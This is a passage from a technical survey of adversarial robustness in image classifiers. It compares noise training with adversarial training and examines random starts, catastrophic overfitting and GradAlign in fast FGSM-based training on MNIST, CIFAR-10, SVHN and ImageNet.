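Goodfellow and colleagues tested noise training as a control for adversarial training. They trained maxout networks on MNIST with either random-sign or uniform noise and attacked them with FGSM. The table compares the results, at an epsilon of 0.25, with those of a network trained only on clean images and one trained partly on FGSM examples.

| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
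|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random-sign noise | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Neither kind of noise made much difference. Random-sign noise did slightly better than uniform noise, as expected from its threefold penalty, but the four-point gap could be due to chance because the comparison used only one network for each kind of noise.

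FGSM is a weak attack, but the result for noise is still conclusive for these networks, because a network that fails against FGSM fails against any attacker who can use it. For the adversarially trained network, 17.9% is only a lower limit on the error, since it was trained and tested on the same one-step attack. FGSM examples computed on the original network caused an error of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one. This suggests that the gain is partly real, since the network's resistance does not depend entirely on its own gradients misleading the attacker.

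Goodfellow and colleagues explained the difference by treating adversarial training as a search for hard examples among the noisy copies of an image. Because mean-zero noise cancels out along the gradient on average, a training step on a random copy usually does little to correct the network's weaknesses. Adversarial training instead uses a copy that is hard for the current network to classify, and chooses a new one as the network changes. They also compared this to active learning, in which a model selects the examples to be labelled, except that here the label comes from the nearby clean image instead of a person.

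A program could also search for the worst perturbation without gradients, by drawing many noisy copies of an image and training on the one with the highest loss. In the linear model with equal-sized weights, this would work poorly. The worst perturbation is 96 standard deviations from the mean, and a single gradient computation finds it exactly. On average, the best of ten random draws reaches about 1.5 standard deviations, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9, or 5% of the maximum.

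### Noise-trained networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes

The MNIST networks from 2014 are small and old, so more recent experiments by Sutton and colleagues are a useful check. They trained networks on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with fresh noise drawn from the cubes and matching balls described earlier. They then applied their usual attack along the loss gradient, up to an L2 length of 5.

Susceptibility is the share of correctly classified test images for which the attack succeeds. The last two columns are averages over all nine pairs.

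| Half-width of the noise | Aeroplane–automobile: accuracy | Susceptibility | Cat–deer: accuracy | Susceptibility | Nine pairs: accuracy | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 96.45% | 86.88% | 86.70% | 92.85% | 93.30% | 89.99% |
| 0.1 | 96.40% | 85.63% | 85.90% | 99.88% | 92.27% | 94.25% |
| 0.5 | 89.50% | 74.36% | 82.80% | 99.03% | 88.56% | 93.25% |
| 1.0 | 84.00% | 74.40% | 80.40% | 98.07% | 84.05% | 90.23% |

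Training on noise reduced susceptibility for aeroplanes and automobiles but increased it for cats and deer. With noise from the smallest cube, susceptibility rose for seven of the nine pairs. Average susceptibility was no lower than the untreated average at any noise size, while average accuracy dropped by nine points. Ball noise gave similar results, with average susceptibilities of 95.55%, 92.99% and 90.71%, so the shape of the noise mattered little when its length was the same.

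Susceptibility excludes images that the network already gets wrong, which can make a less accurate network look safer. A noise-trained network may misclassify the images closest to its boundary, and these then no longer count as attackable. Measuring the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both before and during the attack avoids this problem. For aeroplanes and automobiles, this share rose from 12.7% without noise to 22.9% at a half-width of 0.5, but for cats and deer it fell from 6.2% to 0.8%.

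The average length of the successful attacks supports a similar conclusion. For aeroplanes and automobiles, it fell from 1.25 without noise to 0.69 at a half-width of 0.1, then rose to 1.01 and 1.25 with larger noise. Sutton and colleagues suggest that large noise may remove some of the smallest attacks, but suspect that the loss of accuracy explains part of this effect.

These figures are not robust accuracies at a fixed epsilon. An L2 length of 5 is ten times the usual bound for CIFAR-10, and the successful attacks on the untreated aeroplane–automobile network changed their most altered pixel by 0.14 on average, more than four times 8/255. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many images would still be classified correctly at 8/255. Its attack is also weak, following a single gradient direction, so PGD would probably flip some of the images that this attack did not. The experiment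 does show that even after training with noise that nearly obliterates the picture, most images still have a harmful perturbation that one gradient can find.

### Gaussian noise and generalisation

Ford and colleagues obtained a better result with Gaussian noise. Zantedeschi and colleagues had proposed training on such noise as a defence in 2017, and Ford and colleagues used it to study how errors on noisy images relate to adversarial examples. For each training image, they drew a standard deviation uniformly between 0 and an upper limit (0.4 in their main experiments) and added fresh noise with that standard deviation, so the network saw both lightly and heavily perturbed images.

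Against a 100-step PGD attack with steps of 1/25 of epsilon, noise training moderately improved robustness, and adversarial training improved it more. This attack is a much stronger test than FGSM or a single gradient direction, and its steps are large enough in total to cross the neighbourhood twice. A few restarts or a gradient-free attack would still have been useful, because testing with PGD alone can overstate robustness. But the improvement is plausible because the noise was so large.

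At σ = 0.4, the coefficient of the Hessian's trace is 0.08, about 490 times that of uniform noise at 8/255. The approximation is no longer accurate for noise that large, but the distance to the decision boundary also shows the effect. If a network misclassifies only 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.4 and the boundary is flat, the boundary must be 0.93 from the image, well beyond the usual L2 bound of 0.5. A network that classified almost all such noisy copies correctly would therefore also resist many attacks.

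It is harder to make a network robust to noise on new images than on its training images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15 until it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly. Its accuracy on noisy test images was only 77.5%, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean test images. Ford and colleagues note that adversarial training has the same problem, since robustness on the training set often fails to carry over to the test set.

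Noise training has clearer benefits when the test images are themselves noisy. It raised an Inception v3 network's average accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise at five levels of severity. It also improved accuracy on several kinds of blurred, pixelated and compressed images. But accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on foggy images and from 45.2% to 39.0% on images with altered contrast.

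### Noise fixed in advance

Chernyak and colleagues make the most favourable claim for noise alone. They added ten fixed noisy copies of each image to the training set. On CIFAR-10, they used uniform noise between −16/255 and 16/255 and tested the networks with an epsilon of 8/255 and a PGD step size of 2/255. The table compares fixed noise with fresh noise. The figures for fixed noise are averages over five networks. PGD-20 and PGD-100 are attacks of 20 and 100 steps.

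| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.79% | 46.38% | 0.30% | 0.07% |
| Fresh uniform noise | 95.17% | 51.61% | 8.19% | 4.23% |
| Fresh Gaussian noise, σ = 16/255 | 96.11% | 58.41% | 2.78% | 0.57% |
| Clean images and fresh Gaussian noise | 95.00% | 62.00% | 25.54% | 20.30% |
| Clean images and fixed uniform noise | 91.56% | 64.09% | 46.41% | 40.76% |

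Networks trained only on fresh noise behave as expected from the derivation. Even with noise at twice the attacker's epsilon, they score at most 4.23% under PGD-100. Adding clean images to the fresh Gaussian noise raised the score from 0.57% to 20.30%. The derivation does not explain this increase, since clean images only dilute the noise penalty. FGSM scores are a poor guide to robustness, because even the ordinary network scores 46% under FGSM.

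Fixed noise appears to do far better. It reached 46.41% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD training, and its clean accuracy was four points higher. On SVHN, with the same noise range and epsilon, accuracy under PGD-100 averaged 67.80%. A model with 20 copies per image reached 80.21%, compared with 47.50% for the adversarially trained network.

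The training objective does not easily explain the gain from fixed noise. If robustness came from a low average loss, fresh noise should work at least as well, because it samples the neighbourhood more thoroughly. Chernyak and colleagues suggest that fresh noise makes the training loss fluctuate more because the network never sees the same copy twice. They also found that random noise changed the loss of a fixed-noise model by only 0.036 on average, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary model. The fixed-noise model's loss is therefore flat in random directions, but it could still be steep in the direction an attacker would choose.

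The test results suggest that the attacks were too weak. On MNIST, the networks trained with fixed uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3 averaged 99.49% accuracy both on clean images and under 100 steps of PGD at an epsilon of 0.3. Single-step FGSM reduced the accuracy to 98.89%, and adversarial examples computed on sister networks, without access to the network under test, reduced it to 98.40%. An attacker with full access to the network could use those examples too, so a full-access attack should never do worse. When it does, the network's gradients are probably misleading the attack.

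On CIFAR-10, borrowed examples were weaker than direct attacks, but other signs are worrying:

- Average accuracy fell from 46.41% to 40.76% between 20 and 100 steps, so the attack had not finished its work at 20. For the adversarially trained network in the same comparison, the drop was from 45.80% to 45.05%.
- The standard deviation across the five networks was 11.16 percentage points under PGD-100, although their clean accuracies varied by only 0.51. The best network scored 51.92%.
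- Accuracy fell steadily as epsilon grew to 5/255 and more slowly beyond that, while the adversarially trained models kept declining at about the same rate. A search that struggles to use a larger neighbourhood would produce this pattern.

A likely cause is overconfidence. A large network that sees the same ten copies for 700 epochs can drive their loss close to zero, and extreme scores make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Measured robustness under PGD-100 rose from 7.77% with one copy to 21.77% with five and 40.76% with ten. Chernyak and colleagues attribute this to a better approximation of the neighbourhood, but ten points are a negligible sample in 3,072 dimensions, and the figures would also rise if more training on fixed copies made the gradients less useful to the attack.

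Testing the networks with AutoAttack could settle the matter, but Chernyak and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD. Until someone runs a stronger test, the 40.76% is best read as a loose upper limit on robust accuracy.

### Objectives between the average and the worst case

If the average loss is too forgiving and the worst case too expensive to search for, a natural compromise is to give extra weight to the harder noisy copies. Rice and colleagues proposed a sliding scale in 2021. They raise the loss at each noisy copy to a power $q$, take the average, and undo the power at the end:

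$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q$ = 1, this is the average loss. As $q$ grows, the largest losses dominate, and the result approaches the worst case.

Robey and colleagues proposed another compromise in 2022, which asks a network to be robust to most perturbations instead of all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this approach as a bridge between ordinary training, which is accurate but brittle, and adversarial training, which is robust but conservative, and reports a considerably lower computing cost than for adversarial training. In practice, the method minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the hardest share of the noisy copies, such as the hardest 1%. Later researchers used the entropic value at risk (EVaR), a stricter measure that is always at least as large as CVaR for the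 same share:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha = \min_{t>0}\ \frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[e^{\,tL(x+\delta)}\big]}{\alpha}.$$

The three-pixel classifier described earlier shows how these measures differ. Its loss is 0.01 over nearly the whole neighbourhood and 4.6 in one corner that fills 1/8,000 of the volume.

| Objective | Value |
|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.011 |
| Power average, $q$ = 2 | 0.052 |
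| Power average, $q$ = 10 | 1.87 |
| Power average, $q$ = 100 | 4.21 |
| CVaR of the hardest 1% | 0.068 |
| CVaR of the hardest 0.1% | 0.58 |
| CVaR of the hardest 0.01% | 4.6 |
| EVaR at 1% | 2.71 |
| Worst case | 4.6 |

The faulty corner barely affects the average, while a high power or a strict risk measure makes it the main part of the loss. But if the program estimates these values from 100 random copies, all of them miss the corner 98.8% of the time. The program then measures a loss of 0.01 on every copy, whichever objective it uses.

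As the number of pixels grows, the true values also fall further below the worst case. For a linear score with 3,072 equal-sized weights, the hardest 1% of uniform noise shifts the score by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, and EVaR at 1% is about 3.0, compared with 96 for the worst perturbation. Even the hardest one in a million averages 5.0, about a twentieth of the worst case. Giving more weight to the hard noisy copies therefore helps little when no likely copy is very hard. These objectives are better suited to a requirement such as "correct on 99% of noisy copies" than to defence against a gradient attack, and Robey and colleagues had the former purpose in mind.

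### Noise training compared with adversarial training

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training for probabilistic robustness is the best way to achieve it. The benchmark contains 229 networks of ten designs, trained on seven datasets, including MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. It compares six kinds of adversarial training with methods that train on random perturbations, such as CVaR, EVaR and plain training on uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise. For each network, it records clean accuracy, accuracy under four attacks and the share of random perturbations that leave the answer correct.

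In most cases, adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness more than noise training did, with little or no added downside. Training against attacks also made models resistant to random noise, but training on noise did not make them similarly resistant to attacks. This fits the geometry, because moving the decision boundary away from an image in its most vulnerable direction also makes random noise less likely to cross it, while noise training can stop moving the boundary once random noise rarely crosses it.

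Methods that train on random perturbations had higher clean accuracy than adversarial training and a smaller gap between training and test performance. The smaller gap is consistent with the benchmark's theoretical bound for adversarial training, which contains a term that grows with perturbation size and does not vanish as the training set grows. A hybrid method combined the strengths of both groups but needed more computation. It runs PGD from several starting points, looks for an adversarial example surrounded by a large region of other adversarial examples, and trains on that example so that each correction removes as much of the misclassified region as possible.

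The result seems to conflict with that of Ford and colleagues, whose noise-trained network tolerated more Gaussian noise than their adversarially trained one. The size of the noise probably explains the difference. *PRBench* defines probabilistic robustness for perturbations inside a small neighbourhood, where an adversarially trained network makes few errors. Ford and colleagues trained with noise of up to σ = 0.4, far outside the neighbourhood that adversarial training covers, and tested with noise of similar size. Someone who expects heavy sensor noise may therefore still prefer to train on random noise.

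A newer method blurs the line between the two approaches. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, describe adversarial examples as samples from a distribution that favours images both close to the original and high in loss. They prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Here it compares a "distance" distribution, which is Gaussian noise around the image, with a "victim" distribution, which gives more weight to images with a higher loss. Substituting their definitions into the bound reduces it to a simple form:

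$$P(\text{correct}) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta)\big]}{L_{\min}},$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the smallest loss at any misclassified image, which is at least 0.69. This is the same argument that links a low average loss to a low error rate under noise, and the quantity to minimise is the one that Gaussian noise training already minimises.

The program estimates the gradient from adversarial examples instead of ordinary noise. It gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{-cL}$, where $L$ is the example's loss and $c$ is a positive constant, so examples with higher losses count less. With $c$ = 1, three examples with losses of 0.1, 1 and 3 receive 68%, 28% and 4% of the weight. With unlimited samples, these weights would exactly cancel the bias towards high losses, and the method would follow the same gradient as Gaussian noise training. A real batch contains only a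 few samples, nearly all of them adversarial, so in practice the method resembles a gentler form of adversarial training.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report that the method consistently improves probabilistic robustness, and that adding the same weights to PGD training can also improve it. Plain Gaussian noise training also targets probabilistic robustness, so it is the natural baseline for judging how much of the improvement comes from the adversarial samples.

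## Random starting points in one-step adversarial training

Random noise alone rarely produces a harmful image, but a gradient attack can start from an image with noise added. This random start adds almost no computation, because the program only has to draw the noise and add it. In one-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with epsilon at 8/255, it can raise robust accuracy from zero to about 45%. The benefit disappears at larger values of epsilon, and researchers disagree about what the noise contributes.

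### Why gradient attacks start at a random point

PGD follows the same path every time it starts at the clean image, but different random starts can lead it to different local maxima of the loss. Mądry and colleagues used random starts in both testing and training.

The clean image can also be a poor place to compute the gradient. If the loss has a small bump right next to the image, the gradient points up the bump rather than towards a higher maximum farther away. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues therefore put a random step before FGSM in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) to escape such bumps before computing the gradient. This matters more for a one-step attack than for PGD, which computes a new gradient after every step.

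In multi-step training, a random start may bring no benefit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compared versions of two-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With steps of 4/255, the network reached 48.43% accuracy under PGD-50-10 when training attacks started from the clean image, but only 45.06% when they started from a random point. Two steps of this size move a pixel by at most 8/255, so a pixel that starts on one side of its clean value cannot reach the bound on the other side. Steps of 8/255 remove this limit, and with them the random-start version reached 48.07%, still no better than starting at the clean image.

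### One formula for three attacks

de Jorge and colleagues write the one-step attacks in a common form:

$$\delta = \psi\Big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the starting noise and $\alpha$ the step size. The function $\psi$ either clips the result to the neighbourhood or leaves it unchanged. The program draws the noise, computes the gradient at the noisy copy $x+\eta$, moves every pixel by $\alpha$ along the sign of its gradient, and then applies $\psi$. Three attacks follow from different choices:

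| Attack | Starting noise | Step size | Clipping to the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | ε | not needed |
| R+FGSM | random signs of size ε − α | between 0 and ε | not needed |
| RS-FGSM | uniform between −ε and ε | usually 1.25ε | yes |

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues set the step size in their R+FGSM attack to ε/2, which makes the noise ε/2 as well. Each pixel therefore ends at its clean value if the noise and the gradient step cancel, or exactly at the bound if they add up.

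*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) introduced RS-FGSM. Suppose epsilon is 8 brightness levels, the step size is 10, and the starting noise on three pixels is (−6, 3, 5). If the gradient at the noisy copy has the signs (+, −, +), the step gives (4, −7, 15), and clipping gives (4, −7, 8). FGSM with the same gradient signs would give (8, −8, 8).

With a step size of 1.25ε, a pixel reaches the bound unless the noise moved it more than 0.25ε in the direction opposite to the step. On average, 62.5% of pixels reach the bound, and the others end between 0.25ε and ε from their clean values. With a step size of 2ε, every pixel reaches the bound, so the noise affects only where the program computes the gradient.

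### Training with RS-FGSM

Wong and colleagues started by asking why "free" adversarial training produced networks that resisted PGD when FGSM training did not. The free method is a fast one that uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the network. One difference from FGSM training was that it carries the perturbation over from one batch to the next, and they suspected that any start away from the clean image would help.

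They tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an 18-layer network trained for 30 epochs. To save time, they used half-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero. The table gives the results on a single graphics card. The PGD network in the last row used the same speed-ups but trained for 40 epochs.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 accuracy | Minutes |
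|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.21 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Starting from the perturbation left over from the previous batch worked almost as well as starting from random noise, even though it was computed for different images, so the starting point did not have to be random. A random start also did not guarantee robustness, since the network trained with a step of 16/255 had none.

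PGD training scored 4.6 points more than RS-FGSM when both used the new speed-ups. Wong and colleagues concluded that RS-FGSM was as effective as PGD training, and it does match the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD, but that network was trained without the speed-ups. RS-FGSM gives most of the robustness of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. An epoch took 25 seconds with RS-FGSM and 105 with PGD, roughly in proportion to their two and eight gradient computations per update.

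FGSM is a weak attack, so these networks might still have adversarial examples that PGD fails to find. Wong and colleagues tested this on two small MNIST networks by exact verification, which proves for each image whether the neighbourhood contains an adversarial example. They trained at an epsilon of 0.3 but verified at 0.1, because the calculation at 0.3 was too large to finish. The RS-FGSM network was provably correct on 96.8% of images and the PGD network on 96.7%. At 0.3 they had only the accuracy against PGD, which was 88.77% for the RS-FGSM network and 89.90% for the PGD network.

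### Catastrophic overfitting

The networks with 0% robust accuracy at first became moderately robust, then lost all resistance to PGD within an epoch or two, while still resisting the one-step attack used in training. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical training curve for plain FGSM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The collapse came around epoch 23 of 30, and the table shows the test results before and after it.

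| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the loss gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the neighbourhood:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

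Gradient alignment is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the neighbourhood, and FGSM then finds the worst perturbation. A value near zero means that the gradient at the clean image gives no useful information about the gradient a short distance away. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the one-step attack was a good substitute for PGD. Afterwards, the network resisted FGSM because FGSM no longer found harmful perturbations. The ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues showed the same pattern in 2016, resisting the one-step attack but not its iterative version.

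"Overfitting" here means overfitting to the attack, not to the training images, since PGD accuracy drops to zero on the training images too. *Robust overfitting* is a separate problem in which robustness declines slowly on the test set but stays higher on the training set.

Because the collapse is so abrupt, a simple check can catch it. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy against the attack suddenly fell. With early stopping, the plain FGSM network reached 38.86% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14%, compared with 85.18% after full training.

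The collapse can also occur in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. One filter had become an edge detector of a kind known to amplify fine-grained noise. Its output on clean images was mostly negative, so the units it fed into were off and contributed nothing to the gradient. A little uniform noise turned nearly half of them on, which greatly changed the gradient. Setting this one filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

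### Where RS-FGSM fails

A random start raises the epsilon at which the collapse occurs but doesn't prevent it. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to an epsilon of 6/255 and RS-FGSM up to 9/255. At 10/255, the robust accuracy of RS-FGSM was also 0%.

De Jorge and colleagues appear to report an earlier failure. The main text of their paper puts the collapse of RS-FGSM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 6/255 on SVHN. However, their detailed CIFAR-10 results show no collapse at 8/255, and they agree closely with the two earlier studies:

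| RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Epochs | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 30 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 30 | 84.32% | 45.10% |
| de Jorge and colleagues | 30 | 84.05% | 46.08% |

In de Jorge and colleagues' table, accuracy first falls to 0% at 10/255, the next value they tested after 8/255. The statement about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore looks like a slip. All three groups used the same short cyclic schedule. There were small differences between them, such as a maximum learning rate of 0.2 in the first study and 0.3 in the second, but these had little effect.

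De Jorge and colleagues cite two other groups who found that longer training makes RS-FGSM more likely to collapse, so a result at 8/255 after 30 epochs may not hold after 200. The short schedule may work partly because training ends before the collapse occurs.

The limit also depends on the data. On SVHN, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found 0.00% robust accuracy for RS-FGSM at 8/255, with an unremarkable clean accuracy of 95.38%. They saw no difference between training methods up to 4/255, so a collapse at 6/255 is plausible. The type of network matters too. De Jorge and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older design, with plain FGSM at 8/255 and got 44.0% robust accuracy, while their 18-layer network had no robust accuracy after the same training.

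On ImageNet, the two groups even disagree about which method fails. The table gives PGD-50-10 accuracy at 6/255.

| Training on ImageNet | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | de Jorge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 20.6% | 0.08% |
| RS-FGSM | 0.1% | 16.49% |

The other group resized the images during training, but de Jorge and colleagues did not, which may have contributed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat their ImageNet runs with different random seeds. Near the limit, chance may decide whether a run collapses, so these single results are weak evidence for or against a random start.

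### The length of the perturbation

Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit of random starts to more diverse training perturbations. Without a random start, FGSM moves every pixel by exactly epsilon, so the network never trains on smaller changes and might become robust only at the corners of the neighbourhood. As evidence, they found that PGD perturbations computed against a collapsed network tended to lie farther inside the neighbourhood than those computed against a robust one.

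Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by running ten-step PGD training and moving each final perturbation to a corner of the neighbourhood. The network was never trained on points in the interior, yet it reached 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. This kind of diversity is therefore unnecessary, at least when the attack takes several steps.

They proposed instead that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. The length follows from a calculation for one pixel. Suppose that its gradient is positive and that its noise $u$ is uniform between −ε and ε. The step moves it to $v = u + \alpha$, and clipping replaces any value above ε by ε. For step sizes up to 2ε, the mean squared change is

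$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\left(\int_{\alpha-\epsilon}^{\epsilon} v^2\,dv + \alpha\,\epsilon^2\right) = \frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}.$$

The integral covers the pixels that stay inside the bound, and the term $\alpha\epsilon^2$ covers those that clipping puts on it. A negative gradient gives the same result by symmetry. The calculation treats the noise on a pixel as independent of the sign of its gradient, and it ignores clipping to the pixel range. The root-mean-square change per pixel is then

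$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}.$$

At $\alpha$ = 1.25ε, the three terms are 0.333, 0.781 and −0.326 in units of ε². Their sum is 0.789, and its square root is 0.89ε. At ε = 8/255, the root-mean-square change to a pixel under RS-FGSM is about 7.1 brightness levels, and the perturbation's L2 length on CIFAR-10 is 1.54, compared with 1.74 for FGSM. The formula gives 0.58ε for noise without a step, 0.82ε for $\alpha$ = ε and exactly ε for $\alpha$ = 2ε, the step size at which RS-FGSM collapsed.

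The perturbation's L2 length matters because FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss. The main error comes from the curvature term, which grows with the squared length, and RS-FGSM reduces the squared length by 21%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this dependence on length in real networks. They started with perturbations that had every pixel at the bound, then set the perturbation to zero on different fractions of the pixels. The error fell with the L2 length even though the L-infinity norm stayed the same.

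If only the length matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do as well as RS-FGSM. Plain FGSM networks trained with a step of 7/255, stopping early if a collapse began, reached 45.35% accuracy when tested at 8/255. RS-FGSM reached 45.60%, and FGSM with the full step reached 36.35%, so the noise added no measurable benefit over shortening the step.

De Jorge and colleagues tested a variant of RS-FGSM that multiplies the change to each pixel by a random number between 0 and 1. It avoided collapse at every ε they tried, which they took as evidence that combining noise with an attack helps. But the variant also shortens the perturbation to about 0.51ε per pixel, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the noise and how much from the shorter length.

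Other results show that length does not fully explain when training fails. RS-FGSM still works on CIFAR-10 at 9/255, where the formula gives a root-mean-square change of 8.0/255 per pixel, while plain FGSM stops working soon after 6/255. If length alone determined failure, both methods should fail at about the same length. De Jorge and colleagues also found that N-FGSM, which draws larger noise and omits the clip, avoids collapse even though its perturbations are longer than FGSM's.

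An MNIST experiment in *Fast is better than free* also supports this. Wong and colleagues combined the starting noise of R+FGSM and RS-FGSM with half and full steps at an epsilon of 0.3, and trained each combination with ten random seeds. The lengths in the table come from the formula above and the corresponding sum for random signs, again without clipping to the pixel range.

| Starting noise | Step size | Length per pixel | Robust accuracy |
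|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs of size ε/2 | ε/2 | 0.71ε | 34.58% ± 36.06 |
| Random signs of size ε/2 | ε | 0.79ε | 26.53% ± 32.48 |
| Uniform between −ε and ε | ε/2 | 0.66ε | 72.92% ± 10.40 |
| Uniform between −ε and ε | ε | 0.82ε | 86.21% ± 0.75 |

The longest perturbations gave the best and most consistent result. Standard deviations above 30 points suggest that some runs with random signs collapsed while others did not. The type of noise clearly mattered, which fits the original idea of diversity better than the argument about length. Shortening the perturbation can be enough to prevent a collapse, but noise seems to help in another way too.

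### Keeping the gradients aligned

Since the collapse coincides with a loss of gradient alignment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for misalignment to FGSM training. Their method, GradAlign, draws one random point in the neighbourhood of each image and adds

$$\lambda\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255. The random point has a different role from the start in RS-FGSM, because the attack itself begins at the clean image and the noise only tests whether the gradient has changed nearby.

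The penalty made training about three times as slow as with FGSM. It contains gradients with respect to the pixels, and the optimiser needs the penalty's gradient with respect to the network's parameters, so the program has to backpropagate through an earlier backpropagation. Judging by the number of gradient computations, five-step PGD training would take about as long.

The next table compares results on CIFAR-10 without early stopping. The compute for PGD relative to FGSM is measured in gradient computations per update.

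| Training | Relative cost | PGD-50-10 accuracy at 8/255 | PGD-50-10 accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM | 1 | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 3 | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 1.5 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 5.5 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, two-step PGD training takes less compute than GradAlign and is slightly more robust. GradAlign's penalty is worth the extra compute at 16/255, where two-step PGD collapsed in some runs and GradAlign in none. Under AutoAttack, GradAlign's score at 8/255 fell to 44.54%, a normal drop from a PGD result, but at 16/255 it fell from 28.88% to 20.56%. Evaluating with PGD therefore considerably overstates GradAlign's gain at 16/255.

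Other penalties on the gradient also prevented the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255, penalising the size of the gradient gave 13.64%, and results varied widely between runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute GradAlign's advantage to its use of the gradient's direction alone. The strength of the GradAlign penalty still needs tuning. De Jorge and colleagues found that the default of 0.2 did not prevent a collapse in a longer training schedule at 8/255, and they had to raise it to 0.63.

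### Newer explanations of the collapse

Misaligned gradients are a sign that training has collapsed, but they don't explain why it collapses. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2023), Lin, Yu and Liu looked for the cause in the training examples. They call an adversarial example abnormal if the attack step lowers its loss instead of raising it. This can happen when the step passes over a narrow peak in the loss and lands on the far side. They found a few abnormal examples before the collapse and a sharp increase when it began. They think training on these examples distorts the loss further and so produces more of them, which would explain why the collapse is so fast.

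Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images, so that the network later gives a chosen answer for any image containing the pattern. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can contain information about that label. Zhao and colleagues argue that the network learns to use this information through a separate internal pathway and no longer needs to resist the perturbation.

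Zhao and colleagues measured how the signs of the gradient differed between classes in RS-FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. At epoch 5, each class had its own distribution of sign patterns. At epoch 20, after the collapse, the distributions overlapped completely. The final network scored 80.80% on clean images, 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under ten-step PGD. They then changed the training loss to push each image's sign pattern away from the average pattern of its class. The collapse did not occur, and the final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 33.99%.

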